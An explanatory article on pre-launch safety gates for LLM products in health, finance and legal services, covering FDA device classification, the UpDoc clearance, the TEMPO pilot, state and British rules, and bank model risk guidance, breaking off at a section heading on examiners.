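# Safety requirements before launch for LLM products in health, finance and legal services

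## What a launch gate is and who controls it

A launch gate is a decision point where a product must meet safety conditions, written in advance, before its maker can release it or release it to more people. Medicines and aircraft have gone through such gates for decades. Products that run on a large language model (LLM), a program that learns to write text from enormous amounts of existing text, now go through them too, at least when they help people with their health, money or legal matters. Regulators were active in those fields long before LLMs existed, largely because customers often cannot recognize bad advice until it has harmed them.

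Who controls the gate depends on the product. Some products need a regulator's permission before anyone can use them. Many others need no outside permission, and the only gate before release is one that the company, hospital, bank or law firm sets up for itself.

### What goes through the gate

An organisation that releases an LLM product has usually built it on a foundation model, a general-purpose LLM, trained by another organisation. Foundation models are generally not medical devices in their own right, according to *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing that staff of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote for the agency's outside advisers. A product becomes medical, financial or legal because of what the builder adds around the model.

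Suppose a patient who has just had a hip replacement tells the product that one calf has been sore and swollen since yesterday. The product's software retrieves the patient's discharge letter and the hospital's leaflet on hip surgery from a store of documents and attaches the relevant passages to the message. It adds the builder's standing instructions, such as never to change a dose. The foundation model then writes a reply. Before the patient sees it, a filter checks the message and the reply for signs of danger. A swollen calf after surgery can mean a blood clot, so the filter holds the reply back and alerts a nurse.

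A fault in any of these parts can hurt the patient. An out-of-date leaflet will lead a good model to give wrong advice, and a new instruction to keep replies short and reassuring may make the model leave out the one sentence the patient needed. A good filter, however, can make up for a mistake by the model. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), an analysis by a US health-law firm, adds two more parts, the code that controls which step runs when and the screen the patient looks at. Testing the foundation model alone on a medical exam does not measure the effects of the other parts.

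The launch gate should therefore approve the whole configuration. The FDA leaned this way in a discussion paper of August 2026. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the agency's idea of evaluating the final device "as configured" rather than the foundation model on its own. The device's manufacturer would do the evaluating, according to a law firm's reading of the paper, Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). None of this is binding yet, and the FDA's web page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, describes it as neither draft nor final guidance. But the reasoning does not depend on medical device law and applies equally to a bank.

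### The discharge assistant

Suppose a hospital group wants to release a "discharge assistant". Patients who have gone home can ask it about their recovery, and it passes urgent cases to a nurse. Passing a case from the LLM to a person or an emergency service is called escalation. The assistant handles 20,000 conversations a month, most of them about dressings, tablets and when it is safe to drive. In 400 of these conversations, or 2%, the patient needs urgent care.

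Because only 2% of conversations need escalation, ordinary accuracy figures are nearly useless. An assistant that never escalated anyone would be right in 98% of conversations and miss all 400 patients who needed help. If it instead wrongly escalated 5% of the other 19,600 conversations, the nurse would receive 980 needless cases a month, more than twice the number of real ones. The FDA is considering both kinds of error for tools that escalate care. According to Hall Render's summary of the discussion paper, too little escalation may delay treatment, while too much may lead to unnecessary care, anxiety, strain on staff and a gradual loss of trust.

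A product's intended use is what its maker says it is for, for whom and in what setting, and most rules depend on it. For example, the intended use might be to answer discharged patients' questions about recovering at home and to refer urgent cases to a nurse. The maker's wording alone doesn't settle the matter. Under the US definition, as the FDA set it out in 2024, intended use means the objective intent of those legally responsible for the product's labelling, and the product's design or the way it reaches customers can be evidence of that intent. An assistant designed to tell patients whether to go to hospital could well have a medical intended use, even if it displays "general information only" at the top of the screen.

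LLMs make the boundary harder to maintain because they can produce content nobody asked for. The same FDA briefing gives the example of a tool that summarises a patient's visit to a doctor. If the model hallucinates, meaning that it produces false content that may look authentic, the summary could include a new diagnosis that never came up during the visit. The note-taking product would then have acted as a diagnostic product and given a false diagnosis.

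Responsibility is divided between a provider and a deployer, terms that come from the European Union's AI Act. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its own work. A hospital group that commissions the discharge assistant and runs it under the hospital's name is both. If the group had bought a finished assistant under a vendor's brand, the vendor would be the provider and the group would be only the deployer. The company behind the foundation model supplies an important component but does not decide what the assistant is for.

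A hazard is a way in which the product could lead to harm, such as reassuring a patient who needs an ambulance. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all the safeguards are in place. Say the model on its own would miss 40 of the 400 urgent cases in a month and the filter would catch 30 of those. The other ten patients would still get a wrong answer, and the nurse couldn't help them because their cases would never reach her. The residual risk includes those ten cases and any that reach the nurse too late. Residual risk is never zero in a product like this, so whoever controls the gate has to decide how much is acceptable and what to compare it with. One possible comparison is with patients who have no assistant, since they also misjudge their symptoms and some of them wait on hold.

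### Why older approval methods fit badly

A conventional dose calculator takes a few numbers, such as weight and kidney function, and returns a dose. A tester can run it on a representative range of inputs, compare the results with the right answers and be fairly confident about the values in between. Unless someone changes the code, the calculator will return the same dose for the same numbers next year.

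Patients can type anything into the discharge assistant. They misspell drug names, describe chest pain as indigestion and ask about a neighbour's tablets. The FDA conceded in its discussion paper, quoted by Eglovitch, that there may be too many possible inputs and outputs for traditional testing to be practical. A conversation can also begin with general information and end with something close to an order, and a test made up of single questions would miss that drift. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists it among the factors that the agency thinks may change a product's risk.

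The output can also differ from one run to the next. If the assistant escalates an urgent message 95 times in 100, a tester who tries it once will probably see it pass. If all 400 urgent conversations a month had the same failure rate, about 20 patients a month would go without a nurse. Builders can reduce the randomness in a model, which helps, but two patients with the same symptom will still word it differently, and similar prompts can lead to different answers.

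The company that supplies the foundation model may also replace it with a newer version, and the hospital may find out only when the replies change. The earlier approval is then weak evidence about the product, because its main component has changed. Device makers have had a milder form of this problem for years, because many build on ready-made software. In older guidance, which it repeated in its 2024 briefing, the FDA said that a manufacturer in this position "generally gives up software life cycle control, but still bears the responsibility" for the device. At the time of the briefing, the agency had never authorised a device with an "unlocked" AI model, meaning one that can keep learning after release. By August 2026 it was asking the industry how a manufacturer should detect a change that began with the model's supplier, as Arnold & Porter reported.

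The FDA's tentative answer is modelled on medical licensing. Examiners test a young doctor on a range of competencies rather than on every patient she might meet, and senior doctors then watch her practise. The agency has also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The trade has some merit, because no test before release can cover everything patients will type, but it depends on someone actually doing the monitoring. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are looser than they should be, and that in her experience vendors do not always keep their products working well.

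### Four kinds of outside control

Two other hypothetical products help put the discharge assistant in context. A bank's customer assistant answers questions about accounts, cards and loans, and a legal tool drafts small claims, for instance for a plumber whose customer will not pay. All three could run on the same foundation model, but the outside controls on their launch have little in common.

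Product approval is the most direct control, because a regulator examines the product itself and can refuse it. The FDA does this for many medical devices. Its *510(k) Premarket Notification* database shows that it cleared UpDoc, a diabetes app, in December 2025. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* describes the app as using a language model to talk to patients and a fixed algorithm to work out the insulin dose. This control is limited to products that meet the legal definition of a device, and using AI does not by itself make a product a device. The discharge assistant might need this approval, but the bank's assistant and the claims tool would not.

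A regulator can instead license the firm. It then checks whether the people in charge are fit to offer the service and who will answer for mistakes, and it leaves individual pieces of work to them. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) for England and Wales authorised Garfield.Law this way, an AI-based firm whose named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces. A company offering the claims tool as a regulated legal service there would need the same authorisation.

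Banks also hold licences, but a bank normally has its licence long before it considers building an assistant, so the licence does little to delay the launch. Regulators supervise how the bank manages its risks and can step in, but they don't have to approve the assistant before customers use it. In Britain, for example, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) gives firms guidance on what it sees in practice. Its *AI in financial services* (2026) illustrates good and poor practice, drawing on the FCA's supervisory work and on schemes such as AI Live Testing, in which firms try out AI systems with the regulator's support. Supervisors can be well informed because they see many banks, but they may not raise problems with a poor assistant until after its launch.

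Penalties come last, after the product is on the market. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it advertised as "the world's first robot lawyer". The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer and had not hired any lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. The final order, which the commissioners approved in January 2025, requires DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and bars it from advertising that the service performs like a real lawyer unless it has the evidence. The sum is modest, but the basis for the case should worry other companies. The case was about claims with no testing behind them, so the FTC did not need to begin with a customer who had lost in court.

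US state officials are doing similar work with existing laws. PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) reports a law firm's finding that state attorneys general are pursuing AI products sold as replacements for lawyers, doctors or financial advisers, but generally not licensed professionals who use AI as an aid. The maker of the claims tool would therefore run a larger risk by marketing it as a replacement for a lawyer than by selling it to lawyers as an aid. However, the threat of a penalty can prevent a bad launch only if it makes the company check the product first.

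### The internal gate

That checking is the internal gate. People inside the organisation look at the evidence on the product and decide whether to release it, release it to fewer users, or send it back. In a hospital they would include clinicians and whoever runs the nurses' rota, and in a bank, the staff who review its other models.

This may be the only gate before launch for the bank's assistant. The *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies issued in April 2026, excludes generative AI and refers banks to their own governance for anything it excludes. Much of health care is in the same position. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", with companies choosing administrative and similar uses that do not trigger device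 rules. Owens said in the same article that academic medical centres do a lot of their own scrutiny. A small hospital with no AI specialists will find that harder.

The problem with an internal gate is that the organisation judging the product also wants to launch it. Banks have long worked on this problem with their older statistical models. Their regulators use the term "effective challenge" for review by people who know the subject, are independent enough to be objective and have the standing to force a change. The last condition is probably the hardest to meet. To control the gate, a reviewer must be able to delay the release as well as criticise the product.

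The internal gate is still needed even with outside approval. A regulator might find the discharge assistant safe on the assumption that a nurse answers each escalation within minutes. If one hospital in the group has nobody to answer escalations at 3 a.m., the assistant is unsafe there, and only the hospital can know that. In the United States, whether the group also needs a regulator's agreement before launch depends on whether the assistant counts as a medical device.

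## Health: when an LLM feature counts as a medical device

Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease or other condition. The test applies to each function separately, so one app can contain both a medical device and features that the FDA does not regulate.

Three groups of health software fall outside device regulation: administrative tools, general wellness products, and some decision support for health professionals. A builder can check a feature against them in that order. A feature that has a medical purpose and fits none of the three is a device, but the FDA may still announce that it will not enforce requirements that legally apply to it. This is called "enforcement discretion", and the agency can withdraw it.

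### Administrative tools and wellness products

Administrative tools book appointments, prepare bills and keep records. They include LLMs that rewrite a hospital's parking instructions in plain English or fill in an insurance form from facts a clerk has already entered. According to Covington, the FDA has also signalled that some clinical documentation software counts as administrative support. This matters a great deal to makers of AI note-takers.

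General wellness products help people sleep, exercise or manage everyday stress, and make no claims about disease. On 6 January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance to widen this group. It had earlier warned WHOOP, which makes a wearable fitness tracker, that estimating blood pressure was "inherently associated" with diagnosis even if the company tied the feature to wellness. Gonzalez and Newberger explain in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that such an estimate can now be a wellness feature if the product is non-invasive, makes no disease claims and does not guide specific clinical action. The product may suggest that seeing a professional could help, but it may not tell the user that a reading is abnormal. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to confuse people, and they are probably right, since users who are advised to see a doctor will want to know why.

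An LLM can easily exceed that limit on clinical action. A sleep coach that suggests a regular bedtime is well within it. But if a user mentions waking up gasping and the coach replies that this sounds like sleep apnoea, the coach has named a disease, and its maker will need to justify a design that allowed it.

### Decision support for professionals

Clinical decision support is software that helps someone decide about a patient's care. In the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, Congress took part of it out of the legal definition of a device. The software must meet all four of these criteria:

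1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a device that tests samples such as blood, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, about a patient or in general.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives one recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on the software when deciding about an individual patient.

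A tool that reads a patient's record and lists three suitable antibiotics, with the guideline passage supporting each, could meet all four criteria for the exemption. It would lose the exemption if it also analyzed the patient's chest X-ray.

The FDA published its interpretation of these criteria in 2022, and some developers and politicians complained that it added conditions Congress had never written. The January 2026 version is looser in several places. The most useful change for builders concerns software that gives a single recommendation. In 2022 the FDA treated such software as a device, relying heavily on the plural "recommendations" in the statute. Developers apparently had to offer a list of options even when only one made clinical sense. The FDA now intends to use enforcement discretion if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria.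 For example, a tool may suggest one particular approved drug for a doctor to consider, based on the patient's symptoms and history.

The guidance does not define "clinically appropriate", which leaves a gap in the new policy. This is a particular problem for LLMs, which can give a single, confidently worded answer even when good alternatives exist. A tool that names one antibiotic when clinical guidelines allow three falls outside the policy. Its builder would have to test whether the tool offers alternatives when they exist, as well as whether its answer is correct.

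The FDA has also relaxed its position on risk scores. In 2022 it held that any score for a specific disease made the software a device. It now plans to leave alone a function that predicts future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The same function needs FDA review if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours, or if it uses genetic data with no established relevance. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that nobody knows how far beyond 24 hours the predicted event must be for the function to avoid review.

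The FDA also asks for less detail about how the software works. A summary of the general approach may be enough, with the information most important to the decision first. Software for time-critical decisions still counts as a medical device, because doctors don't have time to properly review the reasoning behind its recommendations.

The FDA made these changes without asking for public comment. Commissioner Marty Makary presented them as a boost for AI, although neither guidance document mentions AI. Gonzalez and Newberger think the FDA used to be too cautious about low-risk software, but they question whether it has now put innovation ahead of patient safety, because doctors may receive risk scores that nobody has properly validated. On 7 January the FDA also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices (Sheppard Mullin, *Deregulation on the Menu*, 2026).

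### Why patient-facing software cannot use the exemption

The statutory exemption doesn't cover products that give recommendations to patients. It applies to recommendations made to a health professional, on the theory that the professional can check the reasoning before acting. Suppose the software reports a possible clot, citing a calf that has swollen five days after a hip replacement. A surgeon can weigh that explanation and notice what it leaves out, but the patient usually can't.

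According to the FDA's page for its guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's existing digital health policies still apply to device software for patients and caregivers. CITI Program, a training provider, calls decision support for these users "generally device territory". In drafts that preceded the 2022 guidance, the FDA proposed a more lenient approach, enforcement discretion, for some consumer decision support. It left this out of the final version and did not restore it in the 2026 revision.

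A separate FDA policy on device software is somewhat more favorable to builders, because it places some symptom checkers under enforcement discretion. In January 2026, the agency was planning to revise that policy during its 2026 fiscal year. Covington hoped a revision would clarify the boundary between symptom checkers under enforcement discretion and patient decision support that the FDA regulates. A builder close to that boundary would benefit from asking the FDA before spending a year on the product.

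### Classifying four products

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. If it records only what the doctor and patient said, it is probably an administrative tool. If it also suggests a diagnosis that neither of them mentioned, as in the FDA's example of a visit summary, that function must meet the four criteria or come under enforcement discretion. In a similar case in the January guidance, software may turn a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary with a specific diagnostic recommendation, as long as a professional stays involved and the software never analyses the scan. Covington still considers the status of many documentation tools unclear. A cautious hospital could switch the suggestions off at launch and classify them separately later.

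The exemption best suits a clinician's reference tool. For example, a doctor asks which blood thinner to use in a patient with poor kidney function, and the tool lists the options with links to the guidelines. Showing the basis for an answer is difficult for an LLM. It can cite a real guideline for a recommendation that the guideline does not support, and a busy doctor may see the link without reading the guideline. The builder should check that each cited passage supports the advice next to it. Even then, the tool is only probably exempt, because the FDA has not explained how a medical chatbot for clinicians could meet the criteria.

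A consumer health chatbot is harder to classify because its users choose the topics. Explaining what cholesterol is does not make it a device, but telling a particular user that her chest pain is probably muscular looks much more like diagnosis. Labelling, claims or functions that suggest clinical decision-making can bring even low-risk software under FDA oversight, according to JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*.

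Many mental health chatbots operate without FDA authorisation. In *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, a page from an app maker with an interest in the subject, Moen (2026) checked the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices in late September. The list held 1,614 authorisations, none for a generative AI product that treats a mental-health condition. The FDA's outside advisers had discussed such products in November 2025, but Moen found no guidance or second meeting since.

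The discharge assistant is probably a medical device. It answers patients' questions about their own recovery, so it is more than an administrative tool. It guides clinical action by telling some patients to expect a nurse's call, so it is not a general wellness product. Its users are patients, so the exemption for decision support does not apply. The remaining possible exception is the policy on symptom checkers, but a hospital group would be unwise to rely on it without asking the FDA, because the assistant uses information about the patient's operation and determines who reaches a nurse.

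Showing the assistant's assessment only to nurses would not solve the group's problem. The users would then be professionals, but the exemption does not cover software for time-critical decisions, such as how to respond to a possible blood clot. Escalation, the main reason to have the assistant, is also the feature most likely to make it a device.

### Three routes to market

A device maker in the United States normally follows one of three routes to market. The usual one for moderate-risk devices is the 510(k), named after a section of the statute. The maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market, known as the predicate. The new product must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new questions of safety or effectiveness. If the FDA agrees, it "clears" the product. Much of the evidence can come from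 laboratory and software tests, because the maker has to show that the new product is as safe and effective as the predicate.

If a new kind of low- or moderate-risk device has no suitable predicate, its maker can submit a De Novo request, which asks the FDA to create a new device category. The agency often attaches special controls to the category, such as particular tests or warnings. A De Novo request takes more work than using an existing predicate, but later products can use the first device as their predicate.

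High-risk devices go through premarket approval. The maker must show with its own evidence, which usually includes clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective.

The choice of route for an LLM product depends heavily on how much is left to the model. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) suggests that a 510(k) predicate may be available for a narrow product with fixed clinical logic. Open-ended diagnosis, or triage without fixed criteria for escalation, is described as a poor fit for that route and may require a De Novo request or more clinical evidence. Innolitics is a consultancy that sells advice on FDA review, but its reasoning is consistent with the best-known clearance so far.

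### What the FDA cleared in UpDoc

UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, is a prescription app for adults with type 2 diabetes who take insulin. Its maker announced the clearance in June 2026 and, according to McGuireWoods (2026), describes the app as the first medical device software with patient-facing LLMs. The FDA's file (K253281) describes a more limited product.

A doctor or another trained professional first sets up the treatment in a web portal, choosing the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar target and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient then reports blood sugar readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken, either by typing or by talking to the "UpDoc Agent". A separate part of the software, the Clinical Service, works out the next dose from the professional's settings, and the app gives the patient the instruction.

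Several limits apply regardless of the conversation. A single adjustment cannot change the dose by more than 20% unless the professional chooses otherwise. If a patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan does not cover, the app locks and directs the patient to medical care without interpreting the symptom.

The FDA (2025) cleared UpDoc as substantially equivalent to its predicate, d-Nav, less than three months after receiving the application. d-Nav is an older insulin calculator in which patients enter their data by keypad. UpDoc accepts data by voice and chat, but this difference did not require the De Novo route. The agency classed UpDoc as a drug dose calculator, under a regulation originally meant for lung-function calculators.

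The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists clinical studies as "Not applicable", and the company's summary confirms that it did no clinical testing. The company supplied software documentation at the level the FDA expects when a fault could seriously harm a patient, including a risk analysis, evidence of testing across the expected uses and material on cybersecurity. It also ran usability studies in which patients and professionals carried out the critical tasks. The patients varied in their comfort with technology and in how well they managed their diabetes. A Stanford team had earlier run a randomised trial of voice-based AI for managing insulin, which Innolitics treats as the product's clinical origin, but the FDA's public reasoning does not rely on it.

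Neither public document mentions an LLM or identifies a model, its version or the instructions it receives. Healthcare IT News had reported in 2024 that UpDoc's technology used several LLMs, including GPT-4. When Innolitics wrote its analysis on the day of the announcement, it was not sure whether the company meant K253281 or a newer clearance, so it assumed K253281 for the sake of discussion.

On that assumption, the precedent shows that a conversational product for a serious condition can get 510(k) clearance without a new clinical study if a professional sets the plan and fixed logic computes the dose. It does not show that the FDA would accept an LLM that chooses a treatment or judges how urgent a symptom is.

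It also gives little help with testing the conversation itself. Innolitics argues that the main danger in a design like this is that the model extracts the wrong facts. For example, a patient might say "one-eighty, sorry, one-oh-eight" and the model might record 180. A typical target is 80 to 130, so 108 is within range and 180 is well above it. The fixed logic would calculate correctly, but the wrong reading might contribute to raising a dose from 20 units to 24. The 20% limit makes the mistake less dangerous but doesn't prevent it. The public summaries do not report how often the agent mishears or misrecords a reading, although the FDA may have seen such figures in the full application.

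The hospital group could divide the work as UpDoc does. The LLM would turn each message into a short list of facts, such as "calf swelling, one day, hip replacement", and rules written by surgeons would determine whether to alert a nurse. The surgeons could then check each rule separately. But insulin patients report a fairly narrow set of facts, whereas people recovering from every kind of operation may report almost anything. If 10% of the assistant's 20,000 monthly conversations contained a symptom that the rules did not cover, and each of those went to a nurse, she would receive 2,000 cases a month on top of the 400 urgent ones. The group would also need a predicate device that does something like triage, which an insulin calculator does not.

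### The TEMPO pilot

In December 2025 the FDA announced a pilot that lets selected manufacturers supply a small number of devices for uses it has not yet authorised, while collecting data on how the devices perform. The pilot, called Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO), covers care provided under ACCESS, a payment scheme in Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. ACCESS makes recurring payments for managing a patient's chronic condition, and full payment depends on measurable results.

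The FDA's page *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* lists the entry conditions. The manufacturer must be based in the United States, and patients must use the device as part of clinician-supervised outpatient treatment. The device must not present a potential for serious risk to patients. It must also address one of four clinical areas: early heart, kidney and metabolic disease; established heart, kidney and metabolic disease; chronic musculoskeletal pain; or depression or anxiety. The FDA expects to choose up to about ten manufacturers in each area, or about 40 in all. If a company sells the same device outside ACCESS for the same purpose, the usual rules apply.

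On 22 July 2026 the FDA (2026) named the first participant, the glucose-monitor company Dexcom, whose programme offers patients and professionals AI insights into diet and blood sugar. MedTech Dive reported that Cadence came next, with AI-assisted software for managing high blood pressure. The most striking entry for LLM builders is Limbic's Unpacked, a voice agent that phones patients with depression or anxiety and conducts 20-minute sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*, clinicians review the sessions, receive safety alerts in real time and can take over.

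Supporters of the pilot argue that companies cannot easily win authorisation or payment without data from real use, while insurers and hospitals hesitate to adopt the products that would generate those data (ArentFox Schiff, *Staying on TEMPO*). Newberger (2025), in *You Better Move Fast*, calls the initiative overdue because Medicare has historically not covered many digital health products. Limbic's chief executive, Ross Harper, adds that the existing rules predate generative AI. His company benefits from the pilot, but it submitted more than 100 pages of documentation to join, including nine peer-reviewed studies.

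Newberger also questions whether the FDA has the legal authority to let one company sell a device without authorisation while demanding authorisation from a competitor with a similar product. She sees an inconsistency in the agency inviting makers of unauthorised hypertension devices to apply when it had recently warned the public that blood pressure products without clearance offered no assurance of safety or effectiveness.

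She also asked what would happen when the data collection ended. The FDA has since partly answered this by saying that it expects participants to seek marketing authorisation eventually and will discuss timelines with them. If the data turn out to be weak, it will be harder to withdraw a product that thousands of patients already use.

The FDA may choose not to enforce certain requirements, including its rules on informed consent and ethics board review. Some patients could therefore help produce evidence for an unauthorised device without the protections that a conventional device study would give them. Supervision by a clinician reduces the danger, but it does not replace a patient's informed consent to take part in research.

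The quality of the evidence is also uncertain. The FDA lists performance goals and a statistical plan among the information it would find helpful from applicants, but not a comparison group. People often enrol in a programme when their blood pressure or depression is at its worst, and many would improve somewhat anyway. Without a comparison group, a company could easily mistake that improvement for the effect of its software.

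Law firms disagree about how much the pilot matters. Morgan Lewis (2025) thought it unlikely to change much on the FDA side. That seems right for the industry as a whole, because the pilot has only about 40 places. But early access to Medicare patients could matter a great deal to a company that gets a place. The discharge assistant would not qualify, because recovery from surgery is not among the pilot's four areas and a missed emergency is a serious risk.

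### State laws and the British rules

The FDA's enforcement discretion covers only federal device requirements. States regulate the health professions, and some have used that power to restrict chatbots. In August 2025, Illinois passed a law that bars the use of AI to provide therapy or make therapeutic decisions, though licensed professionals may still use it for administrative and supporting work. An AI voice therapist could therefore be part of a federal pilot and still violate Illinois law. Fierce Healthcare reports that several other states are introducing measures against autonomous AI therapy.

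Since January 2026, California has prohibited AI products from using titles or phrases that imply that a licensed health professional is providing the advice. If the hospital group called its discharge assistant "Nurse Anna", the name alone could break the law, even if its answers were good. State legislatures are changing these rules quickly, so the group's lawyers should check the rules shortly before launch in each state where its patients live.

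In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) oversees medical devices, and the maker's intended purpose again largely decides whether software is one. The makers of most Class I devices, the lowest-risk group, declare their own compliance and register with the agency. From Class IIa upwards, an independent body must assess the device. Limbic was the first company to have a mental health AI product certified in Class IIa, according to Fierce Healthcare, and it offers a chatbot in Britain that supports patients between therapy sessions or on demand.

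British hospitals may have to treat scribes more strictly than American hospitals do, because the same scribe could count as an administrative tool in the United States and a medical device in Britain. NHS England advised in April 2025 that a tool which only transcribes speech is probably not a medical device, but that one which uses generative AI to summarise the consultation probably is. The discharge assistant would probably be a device in both countries, because it assesses individual patients' symptoms and selects which patients a nurse should see.

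## Finance: what supervisors expect before an LLM goes live

A bank can normally launch a customer assistant without a regulator's approval, but it must be able to defend the decision later. Bank examiners, who inspect banks for a supervisor, can ask what the assistant is for, who tested it and who approved its release. If the answers are poor, the supervisor can demand changes to the assistant or to the bank's controls.

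Most banks would prepare those answers through model risk management, the practices they already use to check, approve and monitor their statistical models. Current US guidance on these practices excludes LLMs, but the practices are still the best starting point a bank has, and supervisors in Britain and Singapore expect something similar.

### How banks check a model

Banks use models for tasks such as estimating how likely a borrower is to default. A bank can lose money because a model is wrong, or because someone uses a sound model for the wrong purpose. US regulators set out how to manage both risks in 2011, in a letter known as SR 11-7. They replaced it on 17 April 2026 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text is shorter and less specific, but the main ideas generally carry over, according to *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management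 Guidance for Banks* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Orrick.

A bank starts with an inventory of every model it is using or developing. A typical entry gives the model's owner, purpose, data and version, and the date of the last check. The bank can't check a model it doesn't know it has, and it is more likely to overlook an LLM because a supplier can add one to software the bank already uses.

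The bank then sorts its models by risk. Under SR 26-2, a model's inherent risk depends on factors such as its complexity, its assumptions and the quality of its data. Its materiality depends on how much of the business relies on the output and what the output is for. A simple model that sets the interest rate on 400,000 mortgages is highly material. The bank may only need to list a complicated model that predicts lunch sales in the staff canteen and watch for new uses, because that model is not highly material.

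Validation checks whether a model performs as expected and where it stops being reliable. One part examines the model's design, including the choice of data and the assumptions. Another, called outcomes analysis, compares the model's output with what happened. Suppose a model predicted that 200 of 10,000 borrowers would default within a year, and 310 did. If the bank had decided in advance to tolerate up to 250 defaults, it would have to consider adjusting or rebuilding the model.

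Validation generally comes before a model's first use. SR 26-2 allows exceptions, for example when there is an urgent business need, but the bank should then tell the relevant people about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. A bank could reasonably treat a small early release of an LLM product the same way.

Model validators must be able to provide the "effective challenge" that any internal gate needs. Under the 2026 guidance, the quality of a validation depends more on its rigour than on where the validators sit in the organisation. A small bank could therefore use a qualified colleague from another team or an outside firm. But the guidance warns about conflicts of interest between developers and validators. A validator whose bonus depends on the launch date is not independent, even if she works in a separate department.

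Monitoring continues after launch because customers, products and markets change. Internal auditors, if involved, check that the whole process works and generally do not repeat the validation.

Some of what supervisors expect is hard to apply to an LLM. A bank can check a model that predicts loan defaults against whether borrowers repay. But when an assistant explains an overdraft fee, no later event shows whether the explanation was right, so someone has to compare the reply with the bank's list of charges. Checking an LLM's design is also hard, because the bank usually knows little about how the developer trained the foundation model. The Federal Reserve accepts that suppliers may withhold code and data, and that comparing a model with other models may sometimes be more practical than examining its theory.

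Other parts of the guidance transfer well to LLMs. SR 26-2 advises banks to assess risks across models as well as individually, since several models may share the same weakness. If a bank's customer assistant, complaints tool and fraud team all depend on one foundation model, a bad update could disrupt all three at once.

### What the US guidance leaves out

SR 26-2 is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it can matter to smaller ones that rely on many complex models. A footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that can take actions as well as produce text) on the grounds that both are "novel and rapidly evolving". This leaves the controls to each bank's own governance.

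The guidance isn't binding, even on the models it covers. The agencies state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", but they add in another footnote that they may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from managing model risk badly.

The exclusion awkwardly leaves some parts of a customer assistant within the guidance's scope and others outside it. The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that turns data into quantitative estimates, and it excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules. The LLM that writes the replies is out of scope, and so is a rule that blocks any transfer above $500. But if the assistant looks up a customer's fraud score, the model behind that score is in scope. Many mistakes will happen when one part uses another's output, for instance when the LLM misreads a correct score. The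 bank would do better to list the whole assistant in its inventory as one item, with one owner.

On a favourable reading, the exclusion gives banks useful freedom. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, presented the April guidance as part of its work to "reduce unnecessary burden". Banks developed their practices under SR 11-7 mostly for models that produce numbers. A bank that applied those practices literally to a chatbot could spend months documenting the theory behind another company's LLM and little time reading what the chatbot told customers. Detailed rules written in April 2026 might also have been out of date by the autumn.

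The less favourable reading is that the agencies removed a familiar standard without replacing it. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, argues that bankers must now sort out many concerns about AI themselves, especially about agents. It cites a finding by Gallagher Re and MIT that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. Few people used generative AI in 2021 and there was little to sue over, so the figure is less alarming than it looks. More usefully, the article warns that standard insurance policies leave significant gaps in cover, so a bank should not assume that its insurer will pay for a chatbot's mistakes.

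Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks must face up to these risks even if the technology is moving too fast for definitive guidance. That is legally correct, but it doesn't tell a bank how much testing is enough. A large bank with experienced validators can probably work that out and will benefit from the freedom. The lack of guidance hurts a small bank without such validators more, because it can't easily tell a sensible testing plan from an inadequate one that a vendor has presented well.

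In April, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Such a request asks the industry for evidence and often precedes new guidance. Quartz (2026) still described it as a plan in June, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December.

### What examiners may ask

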